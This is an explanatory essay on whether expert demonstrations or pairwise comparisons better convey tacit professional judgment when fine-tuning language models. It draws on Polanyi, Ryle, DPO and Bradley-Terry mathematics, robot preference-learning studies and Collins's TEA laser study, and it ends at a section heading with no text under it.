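# Can demonstrations transmit tacit judgment that comparative feedback misses?

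## How models learn from examples and from choices, and what tacit judgment is

A large language model learns from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further so that its replies meet someone's standard of good work. In teaching, medicine or editing, that standard belongs to experienced practitioners, who often can't fully explain it. Developers mostly train models to meet it in two ways. An expert writes the reply the model should have given, or the model produces two replies and the expert picks the better one. The question is whether the written replies convey unstated standards that the picks leave out. Philosophers considered a similar question about human learners in the 1940s. Their arguments still shape the discussion, though they apply to this question less directly than one might expect.

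### A wrong answer and two replies

In an online tutoring conversation, a pupil is asked for the value of 6 times 9 + 2 and answers 99. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) includes two replies to this mistake, which the language model GPT-4o wrote under different guidance. One directs the pupil back to 6 times 9 and asks what they get when they add 2 to the result. The other says the confusion is understandable, works through both steps, gives the answer, 56, and invites questions.

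Nothing in the second reply is false, and a competent adult who doesn't teach might well write it, but it solves the problem for the pupil and skips the diagnosis. The obvious slip, adding before multiplying, would have given 66, not 99, so nobody yet knows what went wrong. A tutor therefore has good reason to leave out the 56 and ask for 6 times 9, which is a way of finding out.

Suppose a tutor wants a model to reply in the first way. The tutor can write such a reply as a *demonstration*, an example of the work done as the expert thinks it should be done. The tutor can also pick the first of the two replies, which is a *comparison*, a judgment that one of two responses is better, with no reason given. Or the tutor can write down a rule, such as "let the pupil try again before you give the answer". Rules, rubrics and written principles like this are *articulated criteria*.

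Each of these leaves the learner with something to work out. The demonstration is short, contains two questions and lacks the number 56, and any of these features might be the one to copy. The comparison narrows this down a little, but the two replies differ in length and warmth as well as in whether they give the answer. The rule doesn't help when the pupil has failed four times and is close to giving up. A good tutor knows when to stop withholding the answer, but may have no formula for it. This is *tacit judgment*, a standard that practitioners apply reliably but cannot fully put into words.

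### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". A common example is a cyclist who can stay upright without knowing how, or while holding a wrong idea of how. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explains this by two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them. Attending to each act separately disrupts the ride. Polanyi allows that a motion study may identify some of these acts and that this can help in training, but a learner who has mastered them separately still has to find the knack of combining them. He argues that judgment works the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but can't use that knowledge until bedside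 practice has taught the student to recognise them.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had reached a related conclusion in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), which argues that knowing how to do a thing isn't a stock of known facts about it. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can. The opponent can recite them all and still play stupidly, because he fails to see which maxim the position calls for, or sees it and fails to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others won't help, because he has to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle writes that experts in such matters "can only show what they know".

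Polanyi's and Ryle's arguments support different claims. Polanyi's expert can't state the standard. Ryle thinks it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person succeeds, and cites Aristotle on reasoning and Mrs Beeton on cooking, who extracted principles from practice. But he thinks the listener may be unable to use what the expert states. This matters for language models because a model that has already learned from thousands of lessons might need only the maxim, which Ryle's chess player couldn't use.

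Philosophers still disagree about whether Ryle was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes most of them as siding with him, against "intellectualists" who hold that knowing how is knowing facts of the right sort. Some intellectualists, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, add that a person has to grasp the fact in a particular way. Julia Tanney, in the same encyclopedia's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that one can grasp a fact well or badly, so Ryle's regress starts again. The outcome of this debate matters little for training a model, because a fact that the learner must grasp in a special way is no easier to convey in a sentence than a skill is.

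Both philosophers contrast this kind of knowledge with what can be taught by telling, and neither contrasts showing with choosing. In his strongest passage in favor of showing, reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi says that an apprentice who watches and copies a master picks up rules of the art that even the master couldn't state. That is a reason to expect an apprentice to learn more from watching than from a list of rules, but not more than from repeatedly hearing which of two pieces the master prefers.

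These texts even suggest that choices can carry tacit knowledge. Nobody can describe a face well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd. Polanyi reports that the British police of the early 1960s got round this by having witnesses pick the nearest match for each feature from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and so on. The resulting likeness was only one clue among others, but the witness's choices had conveyed some of what the witness couldn't put into words. How much choices convey seems to depend on the method. *Whole-face procedures for recovering facial images from memory* reports that a later set of techniques, in combination, produced likenesses that people named correctly 74% of the time on average.

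Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, discusses another common example from the literature, people who sort day-old chicks by sex. After four to six weeks of instruction and practice, a newly qualified sorter may sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy. Thornton warns against the legend that sorters have no idea how they do it, since many learned with diagrams that they later outgrew. Still, their whole skill consists of deciding which chick goes where, so there is no separate piece of work to demonstrate.

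Demonstrations can also leave a gap between what the teacher shows and what the learner understands. Polanyi observes that when a teacher explains a word by pointing at instances of it, the pupil still has to make an intelligent effort to see what the instances have in common. Thornton retells Ludwig Wittgenstein's more extreme case of a pupil who learns from examples to add 2, does so correctly up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that he is continuing in the same way. The sociologist Harry Collins concluded from this case that something beyond words must fill the gap between examples and understanding. Thornton, following the philosopher John McDowell, replies that people who share a practice have no such gap to fill. On either view, the examples work only for a learner who already finds the teacher's continuation natural.

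So a finding that demonstrations work better than instructions doesn't establish that they work better than comparisons. A finding that one training algorithm works better than another may not bear on either question, because developers can often use the same algorithm with demonstrations or comparisons. For example, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, train on demonstrations with a method built for comparisons, by treating the expert's text as better than the model's own attempts.

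### What training does with an example and with a choice

The prompt is $x$, in this example the conversation up to the pupil's 99, and $y$ is a reply. The model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after $x$.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) adjusts $\theta$ to make demonstrated responses more probable. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another, so the log-probability of a whole reply is a sum over its tokens:

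$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it, $T$ is the length of the reply and the logarithm is natural. SFT maximises this quantity, averaged over the demonstrations. Suppose, for illustration, that training raises the log-probability of the tutor's reply from −40 to −36. The reply becomes $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely. Other replies lose probability only because probabilities must total 1. The sum has no term that marks the reply containing 56 as a mistake.

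Training on comparisons needs an assumption about how choices come about, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It treats each choice as a noisy reading of a hidden score, the reward $r^*(x,y)$, which is higher for better replies. With $y_w$ for the reply that wins the comparison and $y_l$ for the one that loses, the probability of the choice is

$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

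where $\succ$ means "is better than, in the expert's judgment" and $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number $z$ into a probability. If the tutor's reward is 2 for the reply that holds back and 1 for the reply that gives the answer, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. The tutor picks the first reply about 73 times in 100. Rewards of 102 and 101 would lead to exactly the same choices.

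*Preference optimization* is the general name for training that makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the older route, which general assistants such as OpenAI's InstructGPT took. Developers first fit a *reward model*, a model that learns from comparisons to score responses, by making the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model tries out replies and shifts towards those that score well, to maximise

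$$\mathbb{E}\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score that the reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, gives to the language model's own replies. The second term penalizes the language model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model produced by SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities for replies differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

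*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy (the set of reply probabilities) that does best on the objective above is $\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

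$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi_r$ leaves a loss, a quantity for training to make small. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the change in a reply's log-probability, that is, its value under $\pi_\theta$ minus its value under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For one pair the loss is then

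$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The penalty remains. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that it now acts through the reference model, which the loss uses as the baseline for measuring both changes.

The two arithmetic replies can serve as the pair, again with invented figures and with $\beta$ at 0.1:

| Reply | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability after some training | Change |
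|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the answer back ($y_w$) | −40 | −36 | +4 |
| Gives the answer ($y_l$) | −30 | −36 | −6 |

Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so both changes are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After training, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, the implied chance that the tutor picks the first reply is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The reply with the answer was about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as likely as the other before training, and the two are now equally likely. As the implied chance rises, the weight on this pair's update falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

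The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the log-probabilities had moved by −2 and −12 instead of +4 and −6, the gap would still be 10 and the loss still 0.31, but the model would be less likely than before to write the reply the tutor chose. The lost probability would go to other replies, which the tutor never saw.

### Four meanings of "comparisons miss it"

The claim that comparisons miss tacit judgment may mean that the information is absent in principle, so no number of choices would supply it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same choices if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Choices therefore can't show whether a tutor finds both replies excellent or both poor. However, Rafailov and colleagues also prove that all such rewards lead to the same best policy under the penalised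 objective, so training doesn't require the missing information. Anyone who claims an absence in principle has to name something that choices can't reveal and that the model also needs.

A second meaning of "misses" is that comparisons contain the information, but a model needs too many of them to learn it. Shaikh and colleagues put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of pairs, far more than one tutor will judge. However, Rafailov and colleagues point out that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, it can be easier to say which of two letters is better than to write a third.

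The right response may also be missing from the options. In the standard procedure, the model writes both replies. If it holds the answer back in 1 of every 100 replies, only about 2 pairs in 100 will contrast a reply that holds back with one that doesn't. If it never holds back, the tutor can only choose between ways of giving the answer away. This is a failure of *coverage*, which is whether the responses on offer include, or vary in, the quality the expert cares about. The problem lies in the options rather than in choosing itself, and a tutor can fix it by writing a better reply and putting it in the pair.

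Lastly, the model may have *learned the standard and then lost it in training*. A reward model can rank the compared replies correctly and still give unreliable scores to replies unlike any of them, and reinforcement learning may lead the language model to produce such replies. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty, and the other is to stop the model from settling on a single high-scoring answer. The DPO pair in which both replies became less likely is another example of a loss in training. The expert's choices were sound, and a different algorithm might have made better use of them.

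Demonstrations would be irreplaceable only if comparative feedback could not convey the judgment even in principle. More choices, better options or a different algorithm could in principle fix the other three problems, though the fix is sometimes impractical. Any of the four could explain why demonstrations did better, so the cases that follow, from laser builders to general AI assistants, have to be sorted by which explanation each one supports.

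## How much one example and one choice can tell a learner

Counting can explain two of these problems, too few choices and missing options, at least in a simplified case. Suppose a learner knows that exactly one of 1,024 possible replies to the pupil is ideal, and considers each equally likely to be the one. Information theory measures information in *bits*, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Halving 1,024 ten times leaves one reply, so the learner needs 10 bits to identify the ideal one. A tutor who writes that reply supplies all 10 bits at once.

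*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) points out that a comparison supplies at most 1 bit of information, because it has only two possible outcomes. It supplies a full bit only if the learner thought both outcomes equally likely and the tutor never errs.

Tutors are less consistent than that. If the tutor would choose the same way only three times in four, a comparison carries at most

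$$1 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

At that rate (0.1887 before rounding), 10 bits take at least 53 comparisons, and more if the pairs are badly chosen.

This calculation favours the demonstration because it assumes a flawless writer and a careless judge. We can treat the two alike by describing each reply with ten yes/no traits, such as whether it gives the answer and whether it ends with a question. Ten traits allow $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations. If a hurried tutor gets each trait right only three times in four, the reply carries about 1.9 bits, the same as ten equally careless comparisons that test one trait each. Writing also takes longer than choosing. If a reply takes ten minutes and a choice ten seconds, the tutor can make sixty choices in the time it takes to write one reply. At 0.19 bits each, those choices carry up to 11 bits.

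All these figures are upper limits, because they apply to a learner that weighs every answer perfectly against every remaining candidate, and neither SFT nor DPO does that.

### When the ideal reply never appears

The tutor can choose the ideal reply only if the model happens to produce it. Suppose it does so once in 1,000 tries. Five hundred pairs contain 1,000 replies, and the probability that none of them is ideal is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. The ideal reply therefore appears at least once with probability of about 0.63. If the tutor picks it three times in four when it does appear, the probability that it ever wins a comparison is only about 0.53. Getting a 95% chance of even one appearance takes about 1,500 pairs. (Shaikh and colleagues have tested 500 choices against a handful of writing samples in practice.)

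In the worst case, this is unavoidable. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that use a model with only two possible replies, where the model almost never writes the better one. A learner that starts from that model may need an enormous number of samples, roughly as many as it takes for the better reply to appear.

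Other results depend on whether the pairs stay fixed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theorem by Song and colleagues that, with fixed pairs, methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the pairs cover the whole range of replies. Reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, because the model keeps trying new replies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that a good reply missing from fixed data gets no gradient signal, so nothing in training pushes the model towards it.

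An update that makes one reply more likely in a language model also changes the probability of similar replies, including some that no tutor has seen, because the model doesn't store a separate probability for every reply.

### Learning a standard one trait at a time

Suppose the quality of a reply is a sum of separate traits. Let $f_i(y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ has trait $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the value that the tutor puts on that trait. The difference in reward, on which the tutor's choice depends, is then

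$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[f_i(y_w) - f_i(y_l)\big]$$

The main answer to the coverage argument is that comparisons can identify the best reply even if the model has never written it. Suppose the tutor prefers a long reply that withholds the answer over a long reply that gives it. The tutor also prefers a short reply that gives the answer over a long one that gives it. A learner can combine these preferences and conclude that a short reply that withholds the answer would be best, though neither pair contained one. With ten two-valued traits, ten error-free comparisons that vary one trait each would identify the best of the 1,024 possible replies.

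In the same formula, if both replies have a trait, or both lack it, the bracket is zero and $w_i$ drops out. The tutor's choices on such pairs contain no information about that trait, however many pairs the tutor judges. So if every reply gives the answer away, choosing between them can't teach a model to hold back.

Kim and colleagues build this idea into their definition of coverage. They compare how much each feature varies among replies from the target model, which training should produce, and among replies from the current model. A yes/no trait that appears in a share $p$ of replies has variance $p(1-p)$. If the target model withholds the answer in half of its replies and the current model does so in 1 of 100, the variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, and the ratio of target to current is about 25. If the current model never withholds the answer, its variance is zero and the ratio is infinite.

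Their theorems describe how this ratio affects the number of comparisons needed. They assume Bradley-Terry choices and a model that scores replies as a weighted sum of features. With fixed pairs, cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many comparisons in the worst case. If the model instead generates new pairs after each update, each further tenfold cut takes about the same number of additional comparisons, because the improved model generates more replies that vary in the right ways. The first batch still has to be large enough to contain some sign of what the expert wants. Kim and colleagues also show that a carefully designed set of pairs can remove the dependence on coverage.

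Real language models don't score replies as neat sums, so it is worth checking whether traits cancel in practice. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, did so with a trait that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a reply. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, in several ways:

| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
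|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on replies with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on replies with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

When both replies had three sections, the number of sections barely changed, as the cancellation argument predicts. When the preferred reply had one more section than the other, the model went far beyond anything in its training data and turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs had taught it that more sections are better, but not where to stop. Many professional standards have a stopping point. For example, a tutor may want some encouragement in a reply but not five sentences of it. New pairs from the overshooting model would let the tutor correct this, since few people would prefer 81 headings to 6. SFT on three-section replies brought the number of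 sections closer to three, though SFT on nine-section replies also overshot.

Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern for general quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, on pairs of replies from smaller, weaker models. SFT on the preferred replies lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. Comparisons can therefore improve a model even when both replies come from weaker models. But SFT here copied those weaker models, so the result doesn't apply to demonstrations by experts.

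The weakest assumption may be that the score is a sum of separate traits. Holding the answer back is good after a pupil's first mistake but bad after the fourth, and a brisk tone may suit a short reply but not a long one. An additive score for ten traits has 10 weights. Adding a weight for every pair of traits makes 55, and a score that allows any combination to matter has 1,023. The more a standard depends on such combinations, the less a learner can work it out from separate traits and the more it needs to see the right combination. Ryle's chess player lacked this kind of knowledge, since he knew every maxim but not which one applied to the position.

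### Norms, habits and bad alternatives

The 10-bit figure for a demonstration applies when every trait of the ideal reply matters, but usually most don't. Suppose that only three of the ten traits are norms and that the tutor is indifferent to the other seven. The learner knows there are three norms but not which traits they are or which way each should go. There are 120 ways to pick three traits from ten and 8 ways to set them, which makes 960 possible standards. One flawless demonstration is consistent with 120 of these, because any three of its traits might be the norms, so it cuts the list to an eighth and gives the learner 3 bits.

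More demonstrations help because traits the tutor is indifferent to should vary. If the tutor in effect tosses a coin for each of the seven, the probability that a given trait comes out the same way in all of four demonstrations is $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or 1/8. On average, $7 \times 1/8 = 0.875$ of the seven traits still look like norms, and the probability that at least one does is about 0.61. Eight demonstrations reduce the average to about 0.05.

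People's habits are more regular than coin tosses, though. A tutor who habitually opens with the pupil's name nine times in ten will do so in all four demonstrations about two times in three. If all seven traits are habits of that strength, on average 4.6 of them will look like norms after four demonstrations. More demonstrations won't expose a habit that every expert shares, because it appears in all of them. A model trained on these replies will copy the habit along with the norms. That does no harm if the habit is harmless, but the demonstrations don't show which traits can be given up when they conflict.

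A comparison can separate habit from preference if the habit affects how the tutor writes but not how the tutor judges. A tutor who uses the pupil's name only out of habit will pick either of two replies that differ only in whether they use it. But if the tutor has to choose, four such choices will all agree by chance one time in eight, as four demonstrations do, and testing seven traits with four comparisons each takes 28 comparisons. An "about equal" option, which Bıyık and colleagues gave users in some of their experiments, would settle each trait faster. Comparisons won't help if tutors have come to prefer replies that sound like their own.

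Demonstrations also don't show how bad the alternatives are. A good tutor neither gives away the 56 nor mocks the pupil, so the tutor's demonstrations don't show that mockery is worse. A single comparison between the two replies would show this, though a model may have already learned it from earlier training.

### Better, but by how much

A comparison shows which of the two bad replies is better, but not by how much. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that this can leave a model far from the best it could be, even if the expert never errs and compares as many replies as asked. They assume that a model learns a set of strategies in its original training, and that later training can only change which strategy it uses for which prompts. Because there are far more prompts than the model can tell apart, it has to use one strategy for many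 of them.

Their simplest example has three prompts and three strategies. The version below applies it to tutoring, with invented figures for how much each pupil would learn. Three pupils send the same message, and the model can't tell them apart.

| | Hold the answer back | Give a hint | Give the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pupil 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pupil 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
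| Total | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |

The hint is the best reply overall, but not for any single pupil. A tutor comparing replies pupil by pupil prefers holding back to the hint in two cases out of three, so a method that counts wins will choose holding back. No cleverer method can fix this, because the tutor would make the same choices if the hint were worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and then the hint would total 1.3 and holding back would be right. Zhao and colleagues show that for any model and any training method, there is some goal on which the result falls short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

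*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that no method using only comparisons can always select the most preferred model, because comparisons don't show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Training makes such tradeoffs anyway. In a DPO run reported in the paper, performance on some of the 100 held-out examples tracked got steadily worse.

These results seem to contradict the proof by Rafailov and colleagues that choices determine the best policy, but the assumptions differ. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the expert makes fewer mistakes when the gap in reward between two options is large, so enough repeated choices reveal the size of the gap. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody can verify this pattern of errors and that the learner would have to know it in advance. They also prove that the problem returns in a version of the model where the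 odds depend on the rewards themselves instead of their exponentials. Tacit judgment adds a further difficulty, because the more reliably an expert applies a standard, the fewer errors there are to learn from.

This is the strongest argument that comparisons lack some information in principle, but it doesn't support using demonstrations instead. A tutor who wrote the ideal reply for each pupil would hold back twice, give the answer once and never demonstrate the hint. A tutor who knew as little about the pupils as the model does would write the hint, but would also choose it in a comparison. Numerical ratings supply the missing information. Zhao and colleagues cite a method that keeps the shortfall within a constant factor by adding a few ratings, and the number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

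Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice. Language models sometimes backtrack, meaning they doubt a step and redo it. Like the hint, this wastes time on easy problems but prevents wrong answers on hard ones. For 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't, and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of a human judge. It preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Instructing judges to reward backtracking would help, but only where someone already knows that backtracking is worth rewarding.

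### Two choices from different sets

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put demonstrations and comparisons into one framework. In both, they argue, a person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ and tends to pick one with a high reward:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and is unrelated to the penalty strength in DPO. When $\beta$ is 0 the person picks at random, and as it grows they come closer to always picking the better option. In a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two responses shown, and setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the person could have done.

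If the person chooses without error, a comparison shows that one response is at least as good as one other. A demonstration from the set of 1,024 replies shows that one reply is at least as good as the 1,023 others, but doesn't rank those others. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. If the person compares two paths to the goal, only one of which crosses the rug, their choice reveals that they dislike the rug. It reveals nothing about the goal because both paths reach it, as in the trait-cancellation argument. A demonstrated path around the rug to the goal reveals that the person dislikes the rug and wants to reach the goal, since they could also have stopped short.

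That inference depends on knowing what else the person could have done, but nobody shows the learner those options. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may misjudge them. If a tutor's chat window can't display diagrams, a learner who doesn't know this may conclude that the tutor considers diagrams bad teaching. A comparison avoids the problem because the learner sees both options.

The size of the set also affects how often people err. Suppose the ideal reply has a reward of 2, all 1,023 others have 0, and $\beta$ is 1. In a comparison, the tutor picks the ideal reply over another 88% of the time. Under the same formula, the tutor would write the ideal reply less than 1% of the time, because there are 1,023 others to write instead. Real tutors never consider most bad replies, so the formula overstates how often they write one, but it shows why the same level of care can produce good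 choices and poor demonstrations.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, worked out when this makes comparisons more informative than demonstrations. Their example has three main parameters. $N$ is the number of separate questions about what the person wants. Only one of them matters, and the learner doesn't know which. For that question there are two extreme options, one very good and one very bad, and the learner has to find out which is which. There are also $2K$ safe options, half of them mildly good and half mildly bad. $\beta$ is the person's reliability, as before, and is the same for both kinds of feedback. A demonstrator may pick any option, while a comparison offers the two extremes for one question.

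If $N$ is 1 and there are any safe replies, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at every level of $\beta$. Suppose the only open question is whether the tutor wants the answer held back. The extreme replies plainly hold it back or plainly give it away, and the safe ones are vague encouragement that leans slightly one way or the other. The extreme replies have rewards of 2 and −2 and the safe ones 1 and −1, with $K$ at 4 and $\beta$ at 0.5. About three times in four, the tutor writes a safe reply, which gives only a faint hint of what the tutor wants. A demonstration therefore carries 0.24 bits on average, while the comparison, which offers only the extreme replies, carries 0.47.

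With more questions, a demonstration can become more informative than a comparison. If $N$ is 10, there are 20 possible standards, and a perfectly reliable demonstrator conveys 4.3 bits by picking the one extreme option that reveals which standard is right. A comparison on one of the ten questions has a nine in ten chance of covering something that doesn't matter to the person, and carries 0.1 bits, though a better-designed pair might do somewhat better. For a given $N$ above 1 and a given $K$, which kind of feedback is more informative may depend on $\beta$. In the case that Ghosal and colleagues plot, comparisons are more informative below a $\beta$ of about 1 and demonstrations above it. They found the same pattern in simulations of a larger task, in which a learner had to work out the values of four tile colours from routes across a grid.

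For professional judgment, then, demonstrations should work best when the standard has many unknown parts and the expert performs well, while comparisons should work best when one known question remains open or the expert tends to act cautiously. Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating a person's reliability does more harm than underestimating it, because a learner that overestimates it treats mistakes as preferences. In their study of seven people, who demonstrated with deliberately slippery controls, estimating each person's reliability led to better learning than assuming a $\beta$ of 1.

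### One demonstration before fifteen comparisons

If the early questions are broad and the later ones narrow, it makes sense to start with demonstrations and continue with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found that this order was best in their simulations, and Bıyık and colleagues prove a version of this result for robots that choose their own questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that has already seen one can ask better questions, so demonstrating first is never worse. Ghosal and colleagues criticise the same order as a rule of thumb. Their criticism is compatible with the proof because they analyse which kind of data to ask for, not the order in which to use both kinds.

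Bıyık and colleagues simulated people teaching a car, a lunar lander and a robot arm. One demonstration and 10 comparisons gave the learner as accurate an estimate of what the person wanted as 30 comparisons alone for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm. One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. For the arm, however, three demonstrations were worse than one, though better than none, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well.

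In another set of simulations, a single demonstration came either before or after 15 comparisons. Putting it first was consistently better, but only slightly. Leaving it out was clearly worse, especially when there were few comparisons.

The researchers then had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the second system better at the task and preferred it for future use, though they didn't find it easier. Many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, so their demonstrations fell short of what they wanted. The robots that learned only from demonstrations often gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. When the obstacle was closer to the robot than it had been in training, some didn't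 try to reach the goal. They had learned to avoid the obstacle, but not how much that mattered compared with reaching the goal.

The comparisons did well partly because the robot chose them carefully. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) presents careful selection as the remedy for how little information each comparison carries. An older method selected pairs for which the robot couldn't predict the person's answer. That method would rate a pair of identical movements as ideal, even though the answer would teach the robot nothing. Bıyık and colleagues instead look for pairs where the robot is unsure which one the person will pick but the person will find the choice easy. This rules out asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, because nobody can tell the difference.

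In all these robot experiments, the researchers gave the robot a short list of features that might matter, such as speed, height and distance from the obstacle, and it had to learn only their weights. The robot needs this list to find a pair that isolates one open question. Experts whose judgment is tacit can't write out such a list in full. Their demonstrations may show a trait that nobody thought to list, whereas comparisons can reveal that trait's value only if the two responses happen to differ in it.

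## Laser builders and surgical trainees: what apprentices learn by watching

Polanyi thought an apprentice could pick up rules that the master couldn't state. In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found a good opportunity to see whether this happens, because several British laboratories were trying to build the same new laser and he could ask each of them how they had learned to do it.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

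The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser is a gas laser that works at about normal air pressure, where an electric discharge through the gas tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed seven British laboratories that had copied it or were trying to. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

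Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example of what the written sources left out. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the top electrode. A builder who had only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the electrode was then too long, and its inductance, which slows changes in the current, was too high for the laser to work. A builder who had visited a working laser would make a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. By copying the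 frame, visitors who knew nothing about inductance could meet a requirement that neither they nor their hosts had put into words.

Visits often failed too, and Collins thinks this was inevitable, because the successful laboratories didn't know which features of their own lasers mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly. The precision was unnecessary, like the tutor's habit of opening with the pupil's name, but laser builders could at least discover this by testing their lasers, since a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

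Some of what the articles left out could have been written down. The laboratories were competing, and a member of the Canadian one told Collins that an article proves you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. Some hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. The study therefore makes written instructions look weaker than they need to be. A later article gave far more detail, including manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build a laser from it. The builders still phoned the authors first to check the tolerances, and after the call they switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. Collins published before he knew whether their laser worked.

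### Silk, pork fat and patience

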